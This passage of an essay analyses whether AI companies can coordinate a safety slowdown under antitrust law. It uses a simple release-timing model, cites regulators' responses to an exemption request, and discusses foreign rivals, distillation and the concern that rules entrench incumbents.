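Holland & Knight consider joint investment in safety research less risky than a promise to slow down, as long as each company sets its own dates. In the release formula, such research raises the detection rate instead of lowering the cost of delay. If it doubled the rate for both sellers in the example, each would release sooner, at 19.4, with 3.33 faults, half as many as before (own calculation). Products can therefore become safer without longer testing, though risk compensation could undo part of the gain.

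AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the companies from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes several other current and former officials who think existing law allows cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, acting antitrust head at the Department of Justice, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to work together than the antitrust debate suggests.

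These replies are convincing for joint research and warnings about security flaws, but less convincing for pacing, which needs agreement on dates or rates of progress. Mondaq notes that the government's 2014 policy on sharing cybersecurity information does not necessarily settle questions about release timing. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still raised the question of whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities needs special protection. A government could avoid most of the problem by setting the rule itself, since companies would then not need a private agreement. Amodei also prefers regulation that covers every American frontier developer.

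### Rivals outside the agreement

A rival that keeps working at full speed can take customers from those that wait. NDTV reports that Donald Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears losing to China. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing also dismissed Amodei's proposal, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI.

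An outside rival weakens an agreement but may not make it useless. Suppose that while the sellers in the example wait, an outsider takes a third of the 7.2 in sales that they would otherwise have taken from each other. Delay then costs each seller 4.2, and each releases at about 38 with 3.5 faults. That is earlier than 48.4, the release time with no outsider, but much later than 27.2, the time with no agreement (own calculations).

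For AI, the length of the lead matters too. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are far enough ahead of China to slow down safely, but Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that open models are only about four months behind, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate. If the leaders halved their speed and the others did not slow down, a four-month gap would close in eight months (own calculation). The gap would last longer if the followers depend on the leaders' work. American developers accuse Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. A company that relies on this would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down.

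The risk of being overtaken is a stronger objection to a long slowdown than to a few more weeks of testing before each release. This objection does not apply to a rule that covers everyone who sells in a market. The EU's duties, for example, cover Chinese developers that offer their models there, though such a rule is hard to enforce once a model's weights are freely available.

### Rules that favour incumbents

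A company that is ahead has an interest in slowing everyone down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted by Tom's Hardware, also warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel", although he thinks many of their concerns are genuine.

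The American Conservative argues that regulation would stifle new companies because only large ones can afford to comply. New York's law partly addresses this concern by reserving its most demanding duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The exemption carries a risk, since a small company can also train a dangerous model. If its model passes the computing threshold, a small company must still publish a transparency report and report critical incidents.

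The cost to newcomers also depends on who does the testing. New York has set up a $55 million centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently. If the centre tested small developers' models at public expense, a newcomer could meet a demanding standard without paying for an audit that only a large company can afford.
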